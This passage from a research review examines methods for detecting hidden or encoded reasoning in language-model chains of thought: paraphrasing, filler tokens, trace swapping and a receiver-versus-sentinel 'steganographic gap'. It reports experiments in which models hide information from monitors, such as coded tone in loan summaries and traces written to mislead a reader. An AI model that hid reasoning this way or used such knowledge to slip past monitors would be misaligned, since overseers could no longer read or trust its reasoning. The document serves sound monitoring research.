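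A fall in accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence of a code, unless the experimenter has checked that the paraphrases keep hesitations and second checks. This precaution matters most when the model continues reasoning after the edit. Liu and colleagues measure the answer's probability immediately after the trace, so the model cannot recheck its work.

The recoveries also change how to interpret the mistake test from 2023. Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer after an inserted mistake as a sign that the model was ignoring its trace. Today's reasoning models often flag the mistake and correct it, which also leaves the answer unchanged. In one test by von Recum and colleagues, the strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy after five wrong steps, with room to reason after each. An experimenter now has to read the continuation to tell whether the model ignored the mistake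 or fixed it.

### Cutting out illegible passages

Some reasoning models write passages that people can't follow. In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose had models continue from only the legible parts of their traces. Accuracy fell, and Jose argued that the models made some use of the illegible text.

As with truncation, the fall in accuracy shows that the passages were useful in some way, but not that they contained a code. A garbled passage may contain a readable equation or intermediate result, which is deleted along with it. The cut also leaves a gap that the model would not have produced itself, and Claude lost 7% of its accuracy just from dividing its reasoning into blocks.

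The illegible text may have had a mundane cause. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran part of the study on DeepSeek's R1 through a different hosting company. The original run had made three attempts at each of 100 difficult science questions and used GPT-4o to score how illegible the traces were.

| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
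| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

On the questions where the original host's traces were least legible, its version of R1 was wrong 78% of the time and the new host's version 48%. Some of this gap comes from choosing questions by the original host's worst traces. But the new host's version was also more accurate overall and its traces were easier to read, which suggests that the original host was running a damaged copy of R1.

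Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still argued that a model may benefit from illegible text, even if legible reasoning would have worked better. Nostalgebraist agreed with this distinction and had not tested what happens when the illegible passages are removed. The rerun therefore does not contradict the removal result, but it weakens the case that R1's garbled text reflects something the model learned in training. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing such text in open models, and problems with using language models to judge legibility.

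### Whether models notice the edits

A model that detects an edit might rely less on its trace or deliberately change its answer. The change in the answer would then reflect the model's reaction to the edit as well as the information the edit removed.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the traces from four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) and asked the models to judge whether someone had changed them. The models did no better than chance unless they were warned that this was possible, and even then they did only slightly better, often not by a statistically significant margin. On two of the three question sets, most models could not reliably tell when the second half of a trace was missing.

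The researchers then told the models how one step had changed and asked them to find it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the models found a reworded or deleted step less than 10% of the time. They found an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. In a separate detection test, accuracy fell below chance for a sentence that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step.

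The models were also no better at spotting changes to their own traces than changes to other models' traces. This suggests that they look for general oddities and have no special knowledge of how they normally write. Such oddities can still reveal a paraphrase. Kimi, for example, found one reworded step because the step broke the sentence pattern that the trace used for every other answer option.

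Napa and colleagues' results make a deliberate response to tampering an unlikely explanation when ordinary paraphrases change these models' answers, but they do not rule out the off-distribution effect. An edit can change a model's behaviour without the model recognising it as an edit. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested adopted a paraphraser's confident style simply by continuing it. They also often wrote "wait" after irrelevant text and returned to the problem, which does not require them to suspect interference.

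The result may not extend to closed frontier models, which Napa and colleagues could not test because those models' interfaces do not let outsiders supply the reasoning text. They also relied on what the models reported, and a model could react to an edit without mentioning it. An informal 2025 study they cite found that models were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. A model may therefore be more likely to notice an accidental change of meaning in a reworded trace about a harmful plan than in one about a maths problem.

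### Hidden information that these edits miss

If a model can answer without its trace, destroying a code in the trace may not change the answer. On ARC Easy, the 2023 model got 96% of the questions right with or without reasoning, so a paraphrase test on that set could reveal almost nothing about what the traces contained. *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026) found a similar problem with a more direct method, a pilot experiment that replaced the network's internal activity at the trace's tokens with activity from a run without a trace. The answers often changed little, especially on general questions, although some arithmetic and logic problems had short stretches where the trace mattered.

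The problem grows as models improve. In 2023, reasoning changed the 175-billion-parameter model's answers less often than a 13-billion-parameter model's on seven of the eight question sets. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* on gwern.net lists a 2026 estimate by Woodruff and colleagues that frontier models can solve three-minute problems about half the time without a trace. A paraphrase test on such a model needs harder problems and a no-reasoning baseline to confirm that the trace is necessary.

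Redundant codes are harder to detect because they survive partial paraphrasing. Suppose a paraphraser replaces half of all binary markers with random ones, so that each marker is wrong a quarter of the time. If the model stores a value in one marker, it reads the value correctly 75% of the time. If it stores the value in nine markers and follows the majority, it is right 95% of the time, so the answer's probability would barely fall. Rewording more and more of the trace could reveal such a code, because the probability would stay high at first and then drop sharply once too few markers were left.

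Some paraphrases also change too little. Liu and colleagues told their paraphraser to preserve the exact meaning and approximate length, and a paraphraser that follows this instruction is likely to keep unfamiliar code words as if they were names. This may partly explain why the encoded organism's scores were so close to zero. With the same paraphrasing model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average score was −0.037 in one mode and −0.020 in another, so the settings matter too. A capacity test like Roger and Greenblatt's would measure how much hidden information a given paraphraser destroys.

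Paraphrasability also stays near zero if the trace ends by stating its result in plain words, no matter how much of the earlier reasoning was encoded. Lanham and colleagues avoided this by letting the model write its own ending, but that also let it redo the lost steps. An experimenter could instead delete the concluding statement, paraphrase the rest, and measure the answer's probability without letting the model write anything more. They would then compare this with the answer's probability after the same shortened trace in its original wording.

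## Replacing a trace with filler, another question's trace or another model's

An experimenter can replace a whole trace with a text that shares only some of its features, then measure how much worse the model's answers become. Rewording a trace or cutting it short, by contrast, leaves some of the original text in place.

| Replacement | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filler text | Length | Whether length alone helps |
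| The model's own trace on another question | Length and style | Whether the content matters |
| Another model's trace on the same question | Subject and usually the main steps | Whether the model needs its own way of writing |

### Filler text

In early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than when they answered immediately. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use filler. They trained a small model (34 million parameters) to decide whether any three of the short digit strings in a list add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. With 12 strings, accuracy was 66%, close to guessing, when the model answered immediately, and 100% when a row of dots came before the answer.

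Twelve strings form 66 pairs. Each dot gives the network a place to add up one pair, and a later layer can then look for a third string that completes it. This only works when the steps don't depend on each other, so dots cannot replace a long calculation in which each step needs the previous result.

Learning to use the dots was also hard. Models trained only on dots did no better than models that answered immediately. The successful models had also trained on written solutions that listed the sums of all the pairs. When Pfau and colleagues used solutions whose steps depended on each other, eight of nine training runs failed.

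Current models can use filler without special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The models saw ten worked examples and had to answer without reasoning. In the filler version, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between each question and its answer. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the models.

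| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
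| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The largest gain, 30 points for Opus 4.6, is the least reliable. The model's interface doesn't let outsiders supply the filler, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that this can skew which answers enter the score. The error margin on the 91.7% score is about what 80 answers would produce, although the test had 1,000 problems. The gains for Opus 4.5 don't have this problem and are far too large to be due to chance.

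The columns without filler are no-reasoning baselines, and some are very high. They are consistent with Woodruff and colleagues' estimate of what frontier models can do without a trace.

### Why a gain from filler is not information in the text

The filler $F$ is the same for every question, so its entropy is zero. For any hidden message or intermediate result $M$,

$$I(M;F) \le H(F) = 0.$$

If the experimenter fixes the filler, for example as the numbers 1 to 100, it contains no information about the question, so any benefit from it must come from inside the network. If the model instead chose how many dots to write, from 1 to 1,024, it could store 10 bits in the number of dots.

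An experimenter who compares a suspicious trace only with immediate answers will count the gain from filler as hidden information. The total gain in accuracy has two parts:

$$A_{\text{trace}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{trace}} - A_{\text{filler}}) + (A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{none}}).$$

Only a trace's gain over filler can come from which tokens it contains. If Opus 4.5 reached 60% on the arithmetic problems while writing text with a suspected code, it would score 14.2 points higher than when it answers immediately. Filler alone adds 11.2 points, so only the remaining 3 could come from the code.

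GPT-5.5's gain in Schulz and colleagues' packing task still lacks this correction. The results in the table can't provide it, because GPT-5.5 solved nearly every problem without filler and had almost no room to improve.

The choice of filler matters too. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers and lists of animals. Counting helped Opus 4.5 most but didn't help Qwen3-235B, which gained from other kinds. With Qwen3.5-397B, lists of words reduced accuracy on multiplication to almost zero because the model stopped answering in the required format. A control with one kind of filler can therefore underestimate how much extra length helps. This weakens Roger's finding that counting to 3,000 did not help his copy of Claude, but not Karpov's conclusion that filler did at least as well as hidden reasoning, since a better filler than full stops would only have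 increased filler's advantage.

It is also unclear what the network does during the filler. In one setting, Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication persisted when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them. The network can't have been working on the question at those tokens, so the filler may have helped by shifting positions or attention.

Filler can help a model pursue a goal that the text doesn't reveal, whatever the mechanism. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. It followed this rule for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, and its accuracy on the multiplications it answered didn't fall. The rule is easy to apply because a product is odd exactly when both factors are odd. Filler didn't help significantly with two harder rules.

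Replacing a text can also correct a wrong conclusion drawn from deleting it. In another experiment, the same researchers trained Qwen3-235B to answer two questions in a row, penalizing it if its reasoning on the first contained anything relevant to the second. It answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly, and 94.4% after the researchers deleted its reasoning on the first. Putting a single random token in place of the deleted text restored the full score, so the drop came from having nothing in that position, not from losing information encoded in the reasoning.

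### Swapping traces between questions

Filler looks nothing like reasoning, so a model may do badly with it simply because the text is strange. A trace that the same model wrote for another question avoids most of this problem. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, used such a swap to check whether their models were reasoning invisibly. They had trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school maths word problems.

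1. They collected 128 traces with their answers from each trained model.
2. They sorted the traces by length into ten buckets, with about 13 traces in each.
3. For each question, they replaced the trace with five others from the same bucket, one at a time.
4. Each time, they measured the probability of the model's original answer.

If $x_i$ is a question, $z_i$ its trace, $y_i$ the model's answer and $B_i$ the set of five substitutes, the mean change is

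$$\Delta = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{i=1}^{128}\left[P(y_i \mid x_i, z_i) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k \in B_i} P(y_i \mid x_i, z_k)\right].$$

The buckets keep the number of tokens roughly constant. If the model only needed the extra forward passes, any trace of similar length would work equally well and $\Delta$ would be near zero. The probability mostly fell by 0.84 to 0.92 for the Qwen models and by 0.30 to 0.77 for Llama, while for Gemma it fell by 0.05 to 0.72.

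Sullivan and Koller conclude that none of the models was reasoning invisibly, because every drop was statistically significant. But a significant result shows only that the effect isn't zero. For Qwen, the tokens clearly matter a great deal. For the Gemma version with a drop of 0.05, how much they matter depends on the probability the answer had to begin with, since the drop can't be larger than that. The answer could have lost half of a low probability or a small part of a high one.

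The large drops also overstate how much the model needed its own trace. Traces on these problems usually end by stating a result, so a swapped trace gives the model a wrong answer to copy. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.95 after the model's own trace, 0.30 after filler and 0.05 after another question's trace. Swapping in the other question's trace lowers the probability by 0.90, but 0.25 of that drop comes from the misleading text. A large drop can't fully rule out invisible reasoning either, because a model might work out the answer internally and still follow the wrong result in the swapped trace.

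The main limitation of swapping the trace is that, like truncation, it removes visible and hidden information together. If one model writes its sums in plain figures and another encodes them in its choice of synonyms, both lose their intermediate results when given a trace from another question. Liu and colleagues' Substantivity score has the same limitation.

### How language drifts during reinforcement learning

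The swap was a side check in a paper about why models' reasoning sometimes becomes strange. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the distance between a model's text and human language:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much less likely human traces and answers are under the model than under the true distribution of human writing. The researchers prove that this distance has no upper limit under reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, because the trace can become anything that still leads to the right answer. The distance does have an upper limit under fine-tuning on examples, because this training pulls the model towards a fixed set of texts.

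Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and infer that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. The proof doesn't support this inference, because it measures drift over traces and answers together. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that wrote exactly like a person but was always right would count as infinitely far from human language. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the distance can come from the answers alone, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a human-like trace followed by a correct answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. However, a model could also write the correct solutions that people rarely write, using words in their usual sense.

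The experiments are more informative about what happens in practice. Three other small models read part of each trace, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. The researchers compared the models trained by reinforcement learning with those fine-tuned on examples and added up the difference over all the cut points. A negative total means reinforcement learning made the traces harder to follow. The total was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and 0.02 for Qwen.

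Qwen was also the only model that could already solve many of the problems. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's language drifts when it has to discover new skills. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on three small models and one set of problems, and Qwen may differ from the others in other ways.

The drift was also mild. One Llama model called the price of grooming a dog "the cost of the dog" and still got the right answer. Such a phrase might confuse a reader, but it isn't evidence of a code. The work does show that this kind of training puts no pressure on a model to keep the ordinary meanings of words, so a code could develop without reducing the model's reward.

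### Another model's trace on the same question

Another model's trace covers the same subject but is written differently. If a model relies on private conventions, it should do worse with such a trace than with an equally good one of its own.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the traces of three stronger open models to four weaker ones, 12 pairs in all. The problems came from AIME, MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The first two rows of the table are averages over the models in each group.

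| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models with their own traces | 34% | 57% | 26% |
| Stronger models with their own traces | 77% | 80% | 89% |
| Gap to the stronger models when the weaker ones use their traces | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 3.6 points |

The weaker models did far better with the stronger models' traces than with their own. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, solves only 16% of the AIME problems by itself. At first sight, this suggests that the stronger models' traces contain no important information in a code that other models can't read.

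A complete trace usually contains the answer, so a weaker model given the trace could score just as well if it couldn't read any of the steps before the answer. Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten parts and gave them cumulatively to the weaker model, asking for an immediate answer each time. On AIME, in 94.5% of the cases where the weaker model got a problem right, its first correct answer came only after the trace had stated that answer.

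But when the weaker models could continue reasoning from the partial trace, 88% of their first correct answers on AIME came before the trace had stated the result. In a sample of these cases that the weaker models couldn't solve without help, about half of the partial traces supplied a useful approach and about half supplied concrete intermediate results. This is better evidence that the visible steps are useful to other models. It doesn't show that the original model used only those steps, because the weaker models may have worked out for themselves what they couldn't read in the trace.

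A foreign trace may also lower a model's accuracy simply because it is unfamiliar. Napa and colleagues did not measure this effect, but they included such replacements in their detection test, and the models did little better than chance at detecting them.

### When a foreign trace hides a code

Let $L$ be the accuracy a model would lose if its private code disappeared, $s$ the share of that loss it avoids because the other model uses the same code, and $G$ the gain from better visible reasoning in the foreign trace. If $D$ is the cost of an unfamiliar style, the change in accuracy is roughly

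$$A_{\text{foreign}} - A_{\text{own}} = G - (1-s)L - D.$$

With $L = 10$ points, $s = 0.8$, $G = 5$ and $D = 1$, the model gains 2 points from the foreign trace, and a code worth 10 points goes unnoticed.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the gain from better reasoning would hide the effect of losing any private code. Even if all of Qwen3-0.6B's correct AIME answers depended on a code of its own, losing it could lower the model's score by at most 16 points, while the stronger models' traces raised that score by about 60. To look for a private code, an experimenter would have to pair models of equal ability, use only problems that both solve, and remove the stated answers.

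Shared codes are harder to rule out, because two models may have the same base model, or one may have learned to reason from the other's traces. *CoT-X* (2025) compared eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models and found that traces transfer better within a family than between families. The most likely explanation is harmless, such as a common format, but a code shared within a family would produce the same pattern. Transfer between families was also uneven, with R1's traces helping Qwen3 models more than the reverse, so testing with a single foreign model is unreliable.

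Cheng and colleagues offer slight evidence against a code shared within a model family. When Qwen3-4B supplied the AIME traces and the weaker models had to answer immediately, the two Qwen models improved at almost the same points in the trace as the two from other families. If the Qwen models could read a shared code, they should have improved earlier in the trace. But nearly all of these successes came from copying a stated answer, so the test was unlikely to reveal such a code.

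Sullivan and Koller tested for shared conventions more directly by having models read the traces of their siblings, which had the same base model, data and training method but a different random seed. Siblings trained by reinforcement learning were worse at reading each other's traces than siblings fine-tuned on examples, with a total difference of −0.17 for Llama and −0.09 for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts in its own direction. If so, a sibling's trace would be a useful replacement, because it would probably not contain the same code as the original.

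The Qwen results fit this conclusion less easily. The reinforcement learning runs were better than the fine-tuned runs at guessing answers from each other's partial traces, by 0.56, while outside readers found both kinds of trace about equally clear. A convention shared only among the reinforcement learning runs would produce this pattern, but so would a general difference in reading skill, if fine-tuning had made the models worse at guessing answers from partial traces. Better maths alone doesn't explain the gap, which was still 0.39 between versions with about equal accuracy.

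A private convention can look ordinary. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly while its trace misled the base model it came from. The trained model learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", and continue with false reasoning to a wrong conclusion. It then went back to the first answer, while the base model followed the text to the end. Swapping traces between the two models would expose this convention, but swapping them between two copies that had both learned it would not. A search for strange words would also miss it, because many ordinary traces contain "wait".

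## One trace, two readers: the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues give one unaltered trace to two models, one that may know a code and one that doesn't, and compare how much it helps each one. Swapping traces, by contrast, changes the text and keeps the reader the same. Their comparison requires a measure of how useful a text is to a particular reader, which Shannon information can't provide.

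### When the question already fixes the answer

Suppose a model has to find the smallest prime factor of 8,051, which is 83 (8,051 = 83 × 97, and both factors are prime). The question already determines the answer, so a trace adds no Shannon information about it. But a trace can still help by pointing out that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A reader who sees this can answer immediately, while one who tries the primes in order only succeeds on the 23rd division.

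The difference grows with the size of the number. The product of two 300-digit primes still determines both of them, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them with today's computers.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, note that information theory ignores computation and propose a measure that takes it into account. They choose a class $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all the predictions a certain model can make, and ask how well the best of them can do. For a question $X$, a right answer $Y$ and a trace $Z$, this gives

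$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\bigr],$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z).$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the right answer after seeing the question, and the infimum selects the best predictor in the class. The second line is the usable information in the trace. The class must include predictors that ignore the trace, so the usable information can't be negative on average.

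A reader who knows that the answer is a prime below 90, but can rule out only 2, 3 and 5, has 21 primes left. If it guesses evenly among them, its uncertainty is $\log_2 21$, or 4.4 bits. The trace reduces this uncertainty to zero, so it gives this reader 4.4 bits of information about the answer. It gives none to a reader who can factor the number unaided. If the class contains every possible predictor, the measure becomes Shannon's mutual information.

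Usable information also differs from Shannon information in two ways that matter for codes. First, it is directional, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes. A reader with a calculator can work out the product of two large primes but can learn almost nothing about the primes from their product. Second, processing a text can increase its usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such a transformation creates no new information but makes existing information easier to use. A paraphraser that translates a code into plain words therefore gives outside readers more usable information, even though it can't add Shannon information.

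For a single question, the gain in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability with the trace to its probability without it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that this value can be negative, which means the reader would have done better to ignore the trace.

### The receiver's gain minus the sentinel's

Anwar and colleagues use "receiver" for the model that may know the code. If the concern is that a model leaves notes for itself, the receiver is the model that wrote the trace. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

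An auditor gives both models an auditing task, which consists of a question, a right answer and a way of scoring responses. The task can be the problem that the trace solves. It can also be something else, such as finding out whether the trace describes a way to cheat on a test. Each model attempts the task with and without the trace. If $U$ is the best average score a reader can achieve, the receiver's gain is

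$$I_{\text{rec}} = U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X, Z) - U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X),$$

and the sentinel's gain $I_{\text{sen}}$ has the same form. The steganographic gap and its normalised version are

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \widetilde{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

Suppose both models assign a probability of 0.25 to the right answer to a four-option question without the trace. With the trace, the probability rises to 0.8 for the receiver and 0.3 for the sentinel. The receiver gains $\log_2(0.8/0.25)$, or 1.68 bits, and the sentinel gains $\log_2(0.3/0.25)$, or 0.26 bits. The gap is about 1.4 bits, and the normalised gap is 0.84, so the sentinel misses 84% of the information the receiver gets from the trace.

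In experiments, Anwar and colleagues mostly score accuracy, because comparisons of probabilities between models are brittle and sensitive to style. The plain gap is then in percentage points, but their main results use the normalised gap, which has no unit. If the probabilities in the example were accuracies, the plain gap would be 50 percentage points and the normalised gap 0.91.

The choice of unit can reverse the sign of the gap. If the receiver improves from 50% to 90% and the sentinel from 10% to 30%, the gap is 20 points in accuracy, but it is −0.74 bits if the same figures are treated as probabilities and the improvements are measured in bits. The gap is easiest to interpret when both readers start from the same baseline.

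The normalised gap becomes unstable when the receiver gains little. If the receiver gains 1 point and the sentinel gains none, the gap reaches its maximum of 1, although a 1-point difference could easily be due to chance. An auditor needs both gains as well as their ratio.

Neither version measures bits per token, so the gap is not an estimate of capacity. A trace can hide thousands of bits and still have a gap of zero if those bits are unrelated to the auditing task. For example, a watermark that identifies the company behind a model would usually not change the gap.

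### Traces partly in cipher

Most of the experiments control how much is hidden and check whether the gap changes as expected. In one, the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote traces for MMLU-Pro and for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The same model acted as the receiver and read its traces unchanged. The sentinel read versions in which a random share of the words was in Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. The receiver had nothing to decode, so the experiment tested only whether the gap responds when the sentinel can read less.

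Both models had to answer immediately. The researchers sampled five traces for each question and ten answers for each trace. If a trace lowered a reader's accuracy, they counted the gain as zero, because the reader could have ignored the trace. The table shows the gap in percentage points for two sentinels: the 14-billion-parameter model itself and a related 3-billion-parameter model.

| Words in cipher | GSM8K, 14B sentinel | GSM8K, 3B sentinel | MMLU-Pro, 14B sentinel | MMLU-Pro, 3B sentinel |
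|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | −19.1 | 0.3 | −5.3 |
| 20% | 2.7 | −5.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 23.9 | 24.6 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
| 80% | 51.6 | 51.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 |
| 100% | 59.2 | 58.9 | 26.3 | 26.8 |

With the 14B sentinel, the gap rises smoothly from about zero to the receiver's entire gain. The maximum is lower on MMLU-Pro only because the traces help less there, since the normalised gap reaches 1 on both sets.

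The 3B sentinel shows how the method can miss a code. On GSM8K, this model solved 15% of the problems by itself and 93% with a readable trace, while the 14B model went from 32% to 91%. The 3B model started lower and gained more from the trace, so the gap was −19 points with nothing hidden. The gap was still negative when a fifth of the words were in cipher, so an auditor who treated any negative gap as a clean result would have missed the cipher.

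Subtracting the gap for readable traces would solve this problem, since −5.5 is 13.6 points above −19.1. But this requires traces from the same model that are known to contain no code, and an auditor doesn't have those for a model under suspicion.

### One trace, two auditing tasks

Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so the researchers had the model spell out numbers before applying the cipher. When they skipped this step, the gap nearly vanished. The receiver's advantage on MMLU-Pro was only 2.5 points, even with every word of the traces in cipher, because the sentinel could read the answer from the numbers and equations.

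They then gave the models a second auditing task on the same traces. They had added a mention of testing to about half of the traces, such as a remark by the model that it was in evaluation mode, and asked both readers whether each trace contained one. The gap on this task was 37 points for the fully encoded traces. On GSM8K, with 70% of the words in cipher, the gap was 42 points for detecting the remark and about zero for solving the problem.

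An auditor who had asked only about the maths would have found nothing hidden, even though the sentinel could not read a remark that matters far more for safety. Any test that measures only answer accuracy has the same limitation, including comparing models trained on original and paraphrased traces. But an auditor measuring the gap can choose what to ask, provided they know what to look for and have the right answers.

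### Code words learned in training

In the cipher tests, the researchers did the encoding themselves. For a more realistic test, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on CoinFlip, a puzzle in which the model tracks which side of a coin is up through a series of flips. Training penalised the words "heads" and "tails", and the prompt supplied code words to use instead. One version of the model had one code word for each side, another had two for each, and a third reasoned in plain words.

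| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | Plain words | 0.92 |
| Two code words | Plain words | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 0.29 |

When the same version played both roles, the gap was about zero. This is a useful check on the procedure but not evidence about the text, because two identical readers would gain equally from any trace.

In each of the lower two rows of the table, the sentinel didn't know two of the code words, but the gap was much smaller for the sentinel that knew the other two. If half of its traces had ended on a familiar word and it had guessed the rest, the gap would have been about 0.5. The measured gap of 0.29 suggests that it inferred some of the unfamiliar words from context. This would not have been difficult, since the traces also recorded whether each flip had changed the side. Anwar and colleagues conclude that counting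 unknown code words is a poor substitute for measuring what a sentinel can use.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher and found that the normalised gap generally widened with training, although part of it came from sentinels that often returned an empty answer instead of trying to read the text.

### Time to decode

Requiring an immediate answer puts the sentinel at a disadvantage, because it has no chance to work out a code. The researchers therefore let it reason about the CoinFlip traces, adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped before reaching a set number of tokens. As this number grew, the gap narrowed and the sentinel more often stated correctly what the two code words meant.

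A sentinel with enough time could solve a coin puzzle without decoding anything. The prompt included an instruction not to do this, and the rise in correct decodings suggests that at least part of the improvement came from reading the trace. An auditor who uses this method should also measure how well the sentinel scores without the trace, given the same thinking time. Otherwise, the sentinel's own reasoning would count as information from the text, and the measured gap would be too small.

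The sentinel's prompt also included an instruction to decode any code words, which is a large hint. A monitor that reads ordinary traces would first have to detect signs of a code.

### A paraphraser that translates

The gap can also be a training target. A paraphraser can close it by destroying the code, which lowers the receiver's gain, or by translating the code, which raises the sentinel's. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the traces that used four code words, rewarding it for a small gap and penalising it when the receiver's answers got worse. They trained a second paraphraser with only the penalty.

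| Paraphraser | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 points | 3.5 points | 0.93 |
| Trained only to keep the receiver's answers | 51.2 points | 4.5 points | 0.91 |
| Trained to close the gap as well | 51.1 points | 48.0 points | 0.06 |

In the published samples, the last paraphraser replaced the code words with "heads" and "tails". This gives paraphrasing an advantage over scrambling, because a monitor can then read what the model wrote. It also shows that processing can increase usable information.

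Training of this kind could in principle work on a code that no person knows, because it doesn't use the codebook. It needs a receiver that depends on the code, a sentinel that doesn't know the code, and many questions with known answers. This paraphraser's prompt also included a warning about code words. On harder problems, a paraphraser could earn the same reward by solving the problem itself and writing down the result, so an auditor would have to check that it had translated the original steps.

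### An open code in loan summaries

A text can convey information indirectly and still be usable by any capable reader. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise loan applications and then decide from its own summary. In the training data, nationality alone determined the outcome, with Welsh applicants always accepted and English ones always rejected. A rule based on income and expenses was right only 70% of the time. Training rewarded a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones, and penalised any mention of nationality. The trained model reached about 90% accuracy, so the tone of its summaries conveyed the outcome.

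The sentinel was the same model before this training. With the summaries, both models predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time. The receiver gained 11 points, while the sentinel gained about 22 because it started from a lower baseline. The normalised gap was −1.00, so by this measure the tone is a public signal rather than a hidden one. But the result shows only that the sentinel could use the tone when asked about the decision, not that a monitor would have noticed the bias.

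In a second auditing task, the models had to name the applicant's nationality. The summary helped neither model, so the reported gap was zero. Yet nationality determined every decision, so a reader who knew the rule and could predict 88% of the decisions could have named the nationality equally often. The summaries contained this information, but neither model could use it when asked directly. A model may therefore fail an auditing task about a code that it uses successfully in its normal work.

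The loan task comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in that study also began with an open code based on tone, but after much more training it moved to a private one, which gave it an advantage over an untrained reader. Anwar and colleagues did not reproduce this second stage, because their own training became unstable.

### Six planted codes and an inflated gap

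To compare the gap with paraphrasing, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B to hide nationality in loan summaries with one of six codes and to make decisions from the coded summaries. The trained receivers were right 100% of the time. A sentinel trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries was right 68% of the time on other ordinary summaries, so a clean measurement should give a gap of about 30 points. The last two columns of the table show the gap after a light and a heavy paraphrase.

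| Feature that carries the code | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap in points | After light paraphrase | After heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style of headings | 48% | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Style of lists | 66% | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Choice between two synonyms | 73% | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive voice | 74% | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Sceptical tone with invented risks | 52% | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of facts | 72% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

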